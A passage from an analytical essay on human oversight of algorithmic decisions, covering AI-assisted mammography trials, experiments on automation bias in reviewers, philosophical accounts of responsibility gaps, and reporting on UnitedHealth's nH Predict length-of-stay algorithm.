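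ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction. As a panel of experts notes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, that reduction was not statistically significant. The trial shows that radiologists could do 44% fewer readings without a large increase in interval cancers, but not that the new arrangement prevents them.

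Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared stayed at 98.5%. The rise in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Screening found 76 more cancers with AI (338 compared with 262), while interval cancers, which appear between screenings, fell by only 11 (from 93 to 82). Some of the other 65 might have surfaced at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The extra cancers included 23 that had not spread into surrounding tissue, although about half of these were high-grade (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Later screening rounds should help show how much the extra detection benefits women.

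Lång and colleagues deliberately let radiologists see the scores. They expected low scores to reduce recalls of healthy women and high scores to reduce missed cancers. Since the rate of false positives did not change, they concluded that the scores had not introduced a harmful automation bias. But the false-positive rate measures only unnecessary recalls, and a radiologist who paid less attention after seeing a low score would miss cancers instead. The later figures on interval cancers are more reassuring, although better detection at high scores could hide extra misses at low ones. Lång and colleagues also warn that over-reliance could grow once radiologists come to see the software as safe.

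A different arrangement keeps the radiologists' first judgements independent of the AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set threshold, the examination went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement does not remove the need for a second radiologist.

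MASAI took place at one reading centre with one version of the software, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Software updates can change how work is divided. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. That is probably an improvement, but it changes which women receive that score.

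At least one radiologist read every examination in the trial, so the trial did not test full automation. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI. For other organisations, the result supports varying the amount of human review by risk, but it does not show that the lowest-risk cases need no review.

### Reasons for review other than accuracy

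If cost were all that mattered, the bank should decide its 9,000 easy cases without a reviewer. But a customer may reasonably want a person to hear her case before the bank turns her down, even if the decision stays the same. She may know something that is not in her file, or accept every fact in it and still think the bank's policy is unfair.

Routine review does not give customers a chance to be heard, because a reviewer who spends a few minutes on a file never speaks to the customer. Reviewing all 9,000 easy cases this way would cost the bank £31,500 more than leaving them to the software. If the bank instead offered a conversation to anyone who objected to a decision, and 450 people accepted, it would spend £18,000 at £40 per conversation. Each of those people could explain their circumstances to someone.

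Hearings on request help only people who know they can ask and are able to. Many of the people wrongly accused under Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS never successfully challenged the decision. The case for hearing people before a decision takes effect is much stronger when an organisation plans to accuse them of fraud, freeze their account or reclaim money they have already spent. If a bank refuses a small overdraft that the customer can request again next week, a hearing afterwards is probably enough.

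People can also judge whether applying a rule would be unjust in a particular case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes both error detection and judgements about justice and fairness in its account of human oversight. Dutch parents who had to repay a whole year's childcare benefit over a small undocumented cost needed someone with the power to reduce the demand.

Human discretion can make decisions more or less fair. Lee and colleagues cite research on the Allegheny County hotline, which found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9% when screeners used their judgement and would have been 20% under the algorithm alone. In Kentucky, however, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. An organisation therefore has to compare results with and without human review to find out whether adding a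 person reduces discrimination.

Accuracy and the right to be heard can also conflict. Madras and colleagues suggest that if a doctor is biased against a group, a less biased model should pass the doctor fewer of that group's cases. This could reduce wrong decisions, but members of the group would have less access to a human reviewer because the doctor is prejudiced against them. Replacing or retraining the doctor would be fairer if the organisation can do it. If it can't, it could let the model decide first and offer everyone the same right to a hearing with a different reviewer.

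Human involvement can also prepare an organisation for a rare breakdown. Gaube and colleagues use the term "handover" for people taking over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Staff need to be able to handle ordinary cases without the software, so occasional practice may be more useful than confirming thousands of recommendations.

Each of these reasons depends on what the reviewer can do. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. An overdraft customer gains little from explaining her situation to an employee who cannot change the decision. Before the bank offers hearings, it should decide which decisions the employee may change.

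## Designing the review so that errors are caught

Once an organisation has decided which cases people should review, it can still change what reviewers see, the order they see it in and how long they have. To catch a wrong recommendation, a reviewer first has to form a sound view of the case. If her view differs from the recommendation, she then has to judge which is more likely to be right. Most measures help with only one of these tasks, which may explain why so many have had disappointing results.

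### Explanations that persuade

An explanation gives the facts or reasoning behind a recommendation and is meant to help a reviewer notice when the reasoning is bad. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people recruited online. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered questions from the American law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so each had a chance to correct the other's mistakes. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

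On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words that most influenced the recommendation reached 88%. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the net effect was close to zero. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right and earned a bonus for beating the AI, so they had good reason to look for its mistakes. Highlighting words chosen by a researcher instead of the software did not significantly help either.

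Explanations can also change how often people override an AI's recommendations without making the overrides better. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* describes an experiment led by De-Arteaga, who also studied the child-welfare hotline. An AI guessed from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Participants overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words related to gender than when it highlighted words related to the job. Neither kind of explanation made them more accurate than having none. A developer could therefore reduce objections to its system by changing which words its explanations highlight.

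### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that such failures occur because people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people skipped it.

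In an experiment to test this, participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The AI was right 80% of the time, and some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, because following a line is much quicker than solving such a maze. When the researchers wrote the route out in words ("left, up, right"), participants did no better than with the recommendation alone. In a follow-up, 15 people saw the part of the route beyond the wall in a different colour, and none of them followed the wrong advice.

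The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments used different kinds of explanation. A route through a maze is a proof that anyone can check, whereas highlighted words in a beer review are only evidence for one side and may persuade a reader to stop before a negative ending. One exception in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues fits this account. On the book reviews, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could easily see those mistakes themselves.

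For a loan officer, "credit history: high importance" offers nothing to check. "Unpaid debt of €600 to a furniture shop, last updated in March" does, because he can ask the applicant for a receipt. The bank has to pay for access to the underlying records, and officers need time to read them. (The fraud analysts at the online retailer took longer with explanations and decided no better.)

Even a checkable explanation exposes only some errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed their maze task so that every wrong route visibly crossed a wall. But if a credit model has the right facts and gives one of them too much weight, every line of its explanation will be true, and checking each line won't reveal the error.

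### Stated confidence

A confidence score is meant to show the reviewer where to spend her effort. In the review-sorting experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the AI misjudged eight of the 50 reviews in each set, and seven of those eight were among the 25 with the lowest confidence. Its error rate was 28% in the low-confidence half and 4% in the other. A reviewer with time for only 25 checks could check the low-confidence half and have a chance to catch seven of the eight errors.

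Showing the confidence score takes almost no effort, but the score has to be accurate. Of the recommendations made with 90% confidence, nine in ten should be right. The original scores in these experiments did not match the AI's accuracy well, so the researchers had to correct them before using them.

Everyone with AI help saw the model's confidence, so the experiments do not show how much it added to the recommendation alone. Reviewers may also ignore it, as the Swedish ambulance dispatchers did when they followed high- and low-confidence advice at almost the same rate. Showing the confidence does not protect against wrong data either. A model can report 95% confidence that an applicant will default because its data still list a debt she has repaid.

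Bansal and colleagues added an argument for the other answer when confidence in a recommendation was low, to make the doubt harder to ignore. People then agreed with doubtful recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Warning people that a recommendation may be wrong is of limited use if they can't work out the right answer.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

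Cognitive forcing makes reviewers think a case through for themselves, usually by having them record a judgement before they see the recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 online participants. One group answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's advice. Another saw the advice only if they clicked a button, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it. Comparison groups saw the advice and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

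Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. The AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. The table shows how participants did at picking the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
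| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, although people without AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed. By a rough calculation, the forcing groups must have done about 5 percentage points worse when the AI was right, which cancelled most of their gain when it was wrong. They would have reached 75% accuracy by accepting every suggestion.

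The three versions did not differ significantly. Participants found them more complex than seeing the advice immediately. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a manager who picks a design by staff satisfaction may choose badly. The benefit was uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work improved from 2% to 11% on the full task of finding the ingredient and the best substitute. Others improved from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

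### Forty heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker and colleagues tested forcing on people with medical training, using an AI that gradually broke down. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The instructions described the AI as 96% accurate.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half listened first, gave an answer and a confidence rating, and then saw the recommendation and answered again. The researchers set the AI to be correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none in the last block, where they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

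Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned the AI's decline unprompted. When the researchers asked whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable.

Participants resisted some of the bad advice, since they were more accurate than the AI from the second block onwards. But they were less accurate than the forcing group was in its first answers. Those first answers did not get significantly worse over the experiment, so the physicians in that group could still classify the sounds about as well as before, but they then gave up some of their right answers.

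Forcing did not help overall, and in the last block the forcing group got 52% right, compared with 65% in the other group. The AI was wrong about every recording in that block and there were only two possible answers, so every switch to its recommendation turned a right answer into a wrong one. The evidence that forcing did harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. The groups' results followed significantly different patterns over the four blocks, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09).

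The forcing group's confidence in their first answers fell even though their accuracy did not, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question their own judgement instead of the system.

The experiment cannot show how physicians would respond to a subtler or intermittent fault. Every participant went through the blocks in the same order, and the mismatched traces coincided with the AI's complete failure, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The participants also had no patient to examine and no other clinical information, and having either might have made them more willing to contradict the AI. No group worked entirely without AI, and earlier bad advice may have affected the forcing group's first answers.

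### Training and general warnings

Training is meant to teach reviewers how software fails before they encounter its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the Pakistani trial mentioned earlier, in which 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. Each physician then had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

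Physicians who received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without planted errors, it averaged about 28 points lower on the others.

Twenty hours of training evidently did not prevent the effect in these physicians, though it may have reduced it. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the 14-point gap shows how partly bad advice compares with good advice, not with no advice. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 enrolled participants, six more than the results cover.

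The course took each physician half a working week. That time may be better spent on measures that take effect at the moment of decision. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which such measures improved diagnosis more than education did. Some training now includes practice with the software. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's limitations and then worked with a chatbot.

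A general warning that the software makes mistakes takes up one sentence on the screen. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings with 175 students who sorted images of fictitious tissue samples by colour. The AI was wrong about 10 of 60 samples, always of the same type. One group read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy.

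Later in the AI-assisted task, the uninformed students made significantly more errors on those samples than the students who had read the 20% figure. According to the paper's abstract, emphasizing errors rather than accuracy made the difference, but the two informed groups did not differ significantly. A less specific warning also helped in a second experiment. In a third, people who had the warning and the AI still made more errors than people working without AI.

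Knowing an AI's average error rate is not enough to catch its errors. The uninformed students followed the AI's wrong advice, yet their later estimate of its error rate, 22%, was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate.

### Warnings about a particular case

The group that ran the 44-physician trial then tested a warning that varied from case to case. In the June 2026 preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six written cases to 72 physicians with AI training. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which had serious errors planted in three of the cases.

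One group of physicians saw the recommendations alone. The second group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating averaged scores from three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

These warnings may have worked where an independent judgement did not because they helped with the second of the reviewer's tasks, choosing between her own view and the software's. Suppose there are two possible answers, a physician is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

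a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

If a physician is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is 96% accurate, she should put the chance that the AI is right when they disagree at 86%, so deferring to it is sensible. If the AI's accuracy has in fact dropped to 50%, that chance is only 20%, and she should keep her answer. Cognitive forcing can improve her own accuracy by making her think, but it gives her no new information about the AI's accuracy. Schlicker's participants had their own considered answers and a badly outdated accuracy figure for the AI.

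A traffic light gives the reviewer an estimate of how likely the AI is to be right about the case in front of her. If recommendations marked red are right only 40% of the time, the AI has a 14% chance of being right when she disagrees with it. The light also helps her spend her limited time on the doubtful cases. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two experiments differed in their tasks, participants and scoring, and neither compared forcing with warnings directly.

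The trial by Qazi and colleagues tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it does not separate resisting bad advice from making better use of good advice. The earlier trial used an older model and compared different groups, so the gain does not show that the signals reversed about half of that trial's 14-point loss.

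The planted errors may have made the signals look better than they would in practice, because the three rating models had no part in producing those errors. Language models trained on similar text may well make the same natural mistakes, and would then give a wrong recommendation a green light.

Errors were also unusually common in the trial, where half of the recommendations were wrong. Suppose the lights turn red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. At the trial's error rate, 89% of red lights would flag real errors. If 5% of recommendations were wrong, only 30% of red lights would, and reviewers may learn to ignore them. Querying three more models is inexpensive, but the deployer also has to test the lights on its own cases and at its own error rate.

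### A second reviewer and more time

A second reviewer costs more than a second opinion from software, such as the traffic light, and her value depends on whether she makes different mistakes from the first reviewer. Suppose the first reviewer misses 40 of every 100 wrong recommendations. An equally skilled colleague whose mistakes were independent would catch 24 of those 40. But if 20 of the 100 errors are in files that would mislead anyone, and each reviewer independently misses a quarter of the other 80, the first reviewer still misses 40 and the second catches only 15 of them.

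The second reviewer should therefore decide before she sees the first verdict. If possible, she should also have evidence that the first reviewer lacked, such as a phone call with the applicant.

There is little direct evidence that giving reviewers more time helps them catch errors. Buçinca and colleagues tested a 30-second wait before the advice appeared, which is weak evidence of whether reviewers would catch more errors with ten minutes per file instead of four. Even that short wait would add more than eight hours to a queue of 1,000 fraud alerts.

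Reviewers also need a reason to spend extra time checking. In another maze experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid participants either 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer, and the higher payment reduced over-reliance. A bank that judges its officers by how many files they close in an hour gives them an incentive not to check.

### Choosing measures for a particular review

The time reviewers have and the ease of checking a recommendation considerably narrow the choice of review design. The suggestions below are inferences from these experiments, most of which took place outside real workplaces.

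| Time per case | The recommendation is easy to check | The recommendation is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Show the deciding fact beside the recommendation | Give a case-specific warning and pass flagged cases to someone with more time |
| Minutes | Show the source records and let the reviewer suspend the decision while someone corrects them | Give a case-specific warning, and have skilled reviewers record a judgement first |
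| Days | Ask the person concerned for the missing document | Have a second reviewer decide independently, with new evidence |

A dispatcher handling a possible cardiac arrest belongs in the first row, because the patient could die if she has to wait or write down a judgement. A fraud investigator about to accuse someone of claiming benefits dishonestly belongs in the last row, because a few days' delay usually does less harm than a false accusation.

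Skill matters most when a recommendation is hard to check. A first judgement is useful only if the reviewer is often right when the software is wrong. A newly hired officer may be committing himself to a guess, and would do better to pass doubtful files to a senior colleague. The mammography experiment showed that seniority does not fully protect against error either.

When a reviewer's first judgement differs from the software's, an organisation can also send the case to a second person instead of leaving the reviewer to settle the disagreement herself. The loan officer who judged 200 old loans disagreed with the algorithm on 62 and ended up right on 40 of those. If a senior colleague decided the 62 without seeing either answer and was right about 80% of them, the bank would get about 50 right instead of 40. At 20 minutes a file, the extra reviews would take about 21 hours, or roughly two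 hours for each additional right decision. That is worthwhile for the bank, given what its wrong decisions cost, but not for a shop deciding on €100 of credit. The 80% is an assumption, which the bank can test on the same old loans before it changes anything.

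## Working out who is responsible for a decision

Even a well-designed review misses some errors, and somebody then has to answer for them. Take the woman whose bank refused her a loan over a debt she had already paid off. Asking whether the loan officer who confirmed the decision is responsible could mean asking whether he helped cause the refusal, deserves blame for it, owes her an explanation, or owes her money.

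Different parties can be responsible for causing a decision, explaining it and compensating the person affected. When a bank refuses someone credit because of a low score, the loan officer helps to cause the refusal, as do the credit bureau, the developer and the manager who set the threshold. Whether the officer deserves blame depends on what he knew and could have done. He can tell the applicant what he checked, but only the bank can explain why it uses that score and threshold. If she is due compensation, it should probably come from the bank or the bureau, which earn money from the system.

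Harm can also occur when nobody deserves blame. Suppose the bureau, the bank's data team and the officer each independently catch 90% of wrong entries, and nobody could reasonably demand better. Of 10,000 wrong entries, ten get past all three (10,000 × 0.1³). The bank still owes those ten applicants an explanation and a correction, much as a shop refunds a faulty kettle even though the assistant who sold it did nothing wrong.

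### Many people, each with a small part

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. Writing about government officials, he preferred to judge each person by what they contributed, what they knew and how free they were to act differently. He rejected holding the person at the top responsible for everything, which in a bank would make the chief executive personally to blame for a debt record she has never heard of. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, which would treat a trainee cashier like the manager who wrote the lending policy.

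Judged this way, the officer cannot excuse himself by saying that any colleague would also have confirmed the refusal, because that shows only that he was replaceable. He has a better excuse if nothing on his screen could have revealed the error.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996 and described three further obstacles to accountability. People accept software bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for what it does. An officer who tells the applicant "the system refused you" is blaming the computer. The statement is true but leaves out everyone who chose the system and its settings.

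### Whether learning machines leave nobody to blame

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. In his view, people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can control, and control requires some ability to predict. If a machine changes its own rules as it operates, neither its developer nor its user can predict what it will do, so neither can fairly be held responsible for it.

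The argument does not apply to the case of the paid-off debt, because the model received a record of an unpaid debt and raised its estimate of the applicant's risk, as anyone would have expected. A harder case is a model that has learned an odd pattern, such as a link between default and applying late at night, and so rejects a reliable borrower. The officer could not have foreseen that, but the developer knew that models pick up odd patterns, and the bank chose to use the model and decided how thoroughly to test it. Both can be held responsible for those choices even though neither foresaw this refusal. A gap in responsibility remains only if reasonable testing would have missed the pattern.

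Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are several gaps. In the loan case, they would look like this:

- Nobody may deserve blame for the refusal (a gap in culpability).
- The officer may be unable to give the applicant the reasons for it (a gap in moral accountability).
- If the lender is a public body, its officials may be unable to account for their decisions to citizens (a gap in public accountability).
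- Nobody at the bank may regard wrong bureau records as their job to prevent (a gap in active responsibility).

The list is useful because the gaps need different remedies. Showing the officer the debts behind the score would help him explain it, but would not make anyone responsible for checking the bureau's data. The bank could close the last gap by assigning that task to a named employee, without deciding whether anyone deserves blame for past errors.

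Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a distinctive gap in responsibility. He points out that holding someone responsible covers several practices, some of which are possible even when blame is not warranted. The applicant can demand reasons from the bank and insist that it change its process, even if the officer was blameless. This seems right about the bank, but it does little to help an applicant who cannot find anyone able to give her those reasons.

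Peter Königs asks when responsibility gaps would occur and why they would matter. If everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the error, a wrong refusal resembles an ordinary accident, and people accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. A bank might then avoid testing its model so that it could call every error unforeseeable, but it would be to blame for choosing not to test. Discovering that choice is difficult in practice and requires records of what the bank tested and what it knew.

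John Danaher goes further and argues that some gaps in responsibility may be welcome when a choice is tragic, meaning that every option wrongs somebody. An example is giving the last intensive-care bed to one of two patients who both need it. Letting a machine choose could spare a doctor from living with the decision for years. The loan refusal was not tragic, because someone could have found the right answer by checking one record. Danaher's argument fits a dispatcher with one ambulance and two equally urgent calls much better. Even there, somebody decided how many ambulances to buy, and that person should still have to answer for that decision when software chooses where to send the ambulance.

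In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger, that a person may be blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. She calls this a moral crumple zone, because the person protects the system and its makers from blame as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from the force of a crash. The loan officer is an obvious candidate because his name is on the file, but he could be either a scapegoat or a careless reviewer, depending on how much control he had.

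### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to examine that control. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this effectively only under four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
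- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do the job properly.

By their definition, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and an effective reviewer must also have the right intentions. If a bank says that its officers are not to blame for an error because they could not have known about it, the bank is therefore also admitting that their review was not an effective safeguard against that kind of error.

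Options that only seem to give a person influence, which Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, do not count as causal power. Examples are a broken stop button and an override that the organisation ignores by default. A real but unattractive option still counts.

Self-control can fail without any fault in the person. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Whoever designed such a job should expect lapses. The same reasoning applies to a fraud analyst who misreads the 400th alert of a shift.

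The table applies the conditions to five versions of the loan officer's decision.

| What happened | Does he have an excuse? | Who can fairly be blamed |
|---|---|---|
| The file contained a receipt for the debt, and he had time to open it but did not | No, he could easily have known | The officer |
| The receipt was on page 60, and he had four minutes | Yes, he lacked knowledge | Mainly the manager who set the pace |
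| The screen showed only the score | Yes, he lacked knowledge | Whoever decided to leave out the records |
| He saw the receipt, but the bank routinely ignores overrides | Yes, he lacked causal power | The managers who ignore them |
| He saw the receipt but confirmed the refusal to avoid writing a memo | A weak one, since the override would have worked | The officer, and to some extent the manager who required the memo |

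If the conditions are read literally, the officer in the first row is not responsible, because he never opened the file and so did not know about the receipt. The natural way to fix this problem is to apply the conditions to his earlier choice not to open the file. He had the power, knowledge and self-control to open it, so he is responsible for leaving it closed and for what predictably followed.

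Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same risk if each meets the conditions, so responsibility is not a fixed amount to divide among them. In the last row, blaming the manager for the memo rule does not clear the officer.

The four conditions are a philosophical proposal. Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because that varies with the setting, and they caution against treating their definition as a legal test. It is most useful as a list of facts to establish before blaming anyone.

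### nH Predict and the length of a nursing-home stay

Those facts are disputed in the case of nH Predict, an algorithm used to manage the care of older Americans leaving hospital. The patients have Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65. Some need weeks of nursing or rehabilitation before they can go home, and the insurer pays only while it considers that care necessary.

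Ross and Herman (2023) investigated the nH Predict algorithm for the health news site STAT, using internal documents, court records and interviews with former employees. The algorithm uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of 6 million earlier patients. It then uses the earlier patients' records to estimate how long the patient will stay in a nursing home and gives a target discharge date.

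The algorithm came from a small firm that Tom Scully, a former head of Medicare, bought for $6 million and renamed naviHealth. After several sales, UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion. The developer has since belonged to the same group as the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, although it also works for competing insurers.

At naviHealth, two kinds of employee review a patient's stay. A care coordinator, typically a nurse or therapist, gathers the records, runs the algorithm and talks to the family and the nursing home. A medical director, who is a physician, decides whether to stop payment. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that coordinators may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that care is necessary, the case goes to a medical director. By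 the company's count, naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, or about 16 coordinators per director.

The company and its critics agree on this outline but disagree about how much the estimate influences the result.

| | Former employees and documents, as reported by Ross and Herman | UnitedHealth Group |
|---|---|---|
| What the estimate is for | Managers treated it as a date to hit | It helps people plan care and coordinators schedule their reviews |
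| What the target for length of stay meant | Coordinators who missed it risked discipline or dismissal | It was one of several measures, and managers did not apply it to individual patients |
| How physicians decide | Some deferred to the algorithm over the coordinators' objections | They apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the algorithm |

The former employees and the company each have an interest in their own version. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and one who gave her name had lost her job. The company is defending a lawsuit. The documents about the target are the strongest evidence, because a spokesperson confirmed that the target existed and disputed only how managers used it.

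### A target of one per cent

Ross and Herman report that naviHealth's goal for coordinators in 2022 was to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the total days the algorithm projected, and that the company narrowed this to less than 1% in 2023. The company measured the difference across all of a coordinator's patients, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 goal allowed less than one extra day between them.

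One coordinator had 27 patients. If the algorithm predicted a 17-day stay for each, the total would be 459 days, and the 1% margin would be about four and a half days for the whole group. Ross and Herman describe a patient who the algorithm predicted would leave after 13.2 days, although a prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16. Keeping one such patient in care for those extra days would use more than three times that margin. The coordinator could then meet the target only if other patients left earlier than predicted.

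The 2023 target also counted short stays, including those of patients who soon returned to hospital. On the same figures, a patient who relapsed and returned to hospital after three days would free 14 days for other patients. The target would count the relapse as a saving, even if nobody intended this.

The target would have been hard to meet even if the algorithm were accurate, because its estimate is an average for similar patients and sicker ones will need longer. Past stays are also a poor guide to medical need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that some people leave nursing homes because they cannot pay. A model trained on their records predicts that such patients need less time. naviHealth had published no study of how well the algorithm performed in practice.

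### Who could have changed the outcome

The coordinator's causal power is unclear. On paper, coordinators can approve a longer stay themselves. The former coordinators said that most of their requests for extensions failed, and that managers questioned whether staff who kept asking needed retraining. If coordinators could extend a stay but risked a poor appraisal for doing so, they had a real option and share some responsibility when they did not use it. If managers or physicians routinely reversed the extensions, the option was closer to a pseudo-option. Coordinators seem to have had enough knowledge, since they spoke to patients and recorded that some were not ready to leave.

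Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and naviHealth coordinator, resembles the person in Elish's moral crumple zone. Families screamed at her, and she told them she was only a messenger. naviHealth dismissed her, citing late paperwork and missed performance goals, including the one for length of stay. Her dismissal therefore does not show whether the company would dismiss a coordinator who missed only the length-of-stay goal.

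The medical directors had the most direct power, because no denial could go ahead without them. It is harder to judge how much they knew. In 2021, after staff complained that one physician kept reversing their recommendations, a supervisor told them that the physician was not necessarily reading everything they wrote. A senior manager later said that the company had not known about this and that it trains directors to read the whole file. A director who had time to read the notes and did not is like the loan officer who left the file closed. If the company gave directors more cases than they could read, whoever set the workload bears much of the blame. The published figures include the number of directors but not how many cases each one decides in a day.

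In at least one case, a medical director did cite the estimate. Frances Walter, aged 85, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder in 2019, and the algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days. Two days before her insurer stopped paying, a naviHealth medical director cited that number in arguing that she no longer qualified. She still could not dress or use the toilet without help. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". The case is weak evidence of how UnitedHealth's directors work now, because it happened before UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth and involved a different insurer. But it does show that a physician can formally make a decision and still base it partly on the prediction.

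If the reporting is accurate, the managers who set the target probably bear the most responsibility, because they could have changed it at any time. Employees had been raising alarms since 2021 about patients who lost coverage while still on intravenous antibiotics, though it is not certain how far up the company those complaints went. The developer has a stronger defence than the managers, because several former employees said the algorithm was useful and the problem was how the company applied it. Scully told Ross and Herman that the tool was valuable when he owned the company and that he did not know how UnitedHealth used it. But the developer chose to predict past lengths of stay, which is not the same as predicting how long a patient needs care.

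The insurer's statement that physicians decide does not remove its responsibility. If physicians made every decision themselves, then the insurer's physicians wrongly denied care to patients who later won their appeals. If they deferred to the algorithm, then the insurer let a prediction determine decisions that it had told members doctors would make. Neither case leaves the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described. This is a problem of many hands, and the missing information is more about targets, workloads and instructions than about how the software works.

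The insurer can also owe money before anyone has decided who is to blame. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for Dolores Millam's nursing home in August 2020, shortly after the date the algorithm had predicted, although she could not put weight on her broken leg. She lost her first two appeals, one to the insurer and one to an outside reviewer. By the time a judge ruled that the insurer should pay for her stay in full, the bill had reached almost $40,000. The judge did not decide whether a coordinator, a physician or a manager had acted badly.

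### What denial rates can and cannot show

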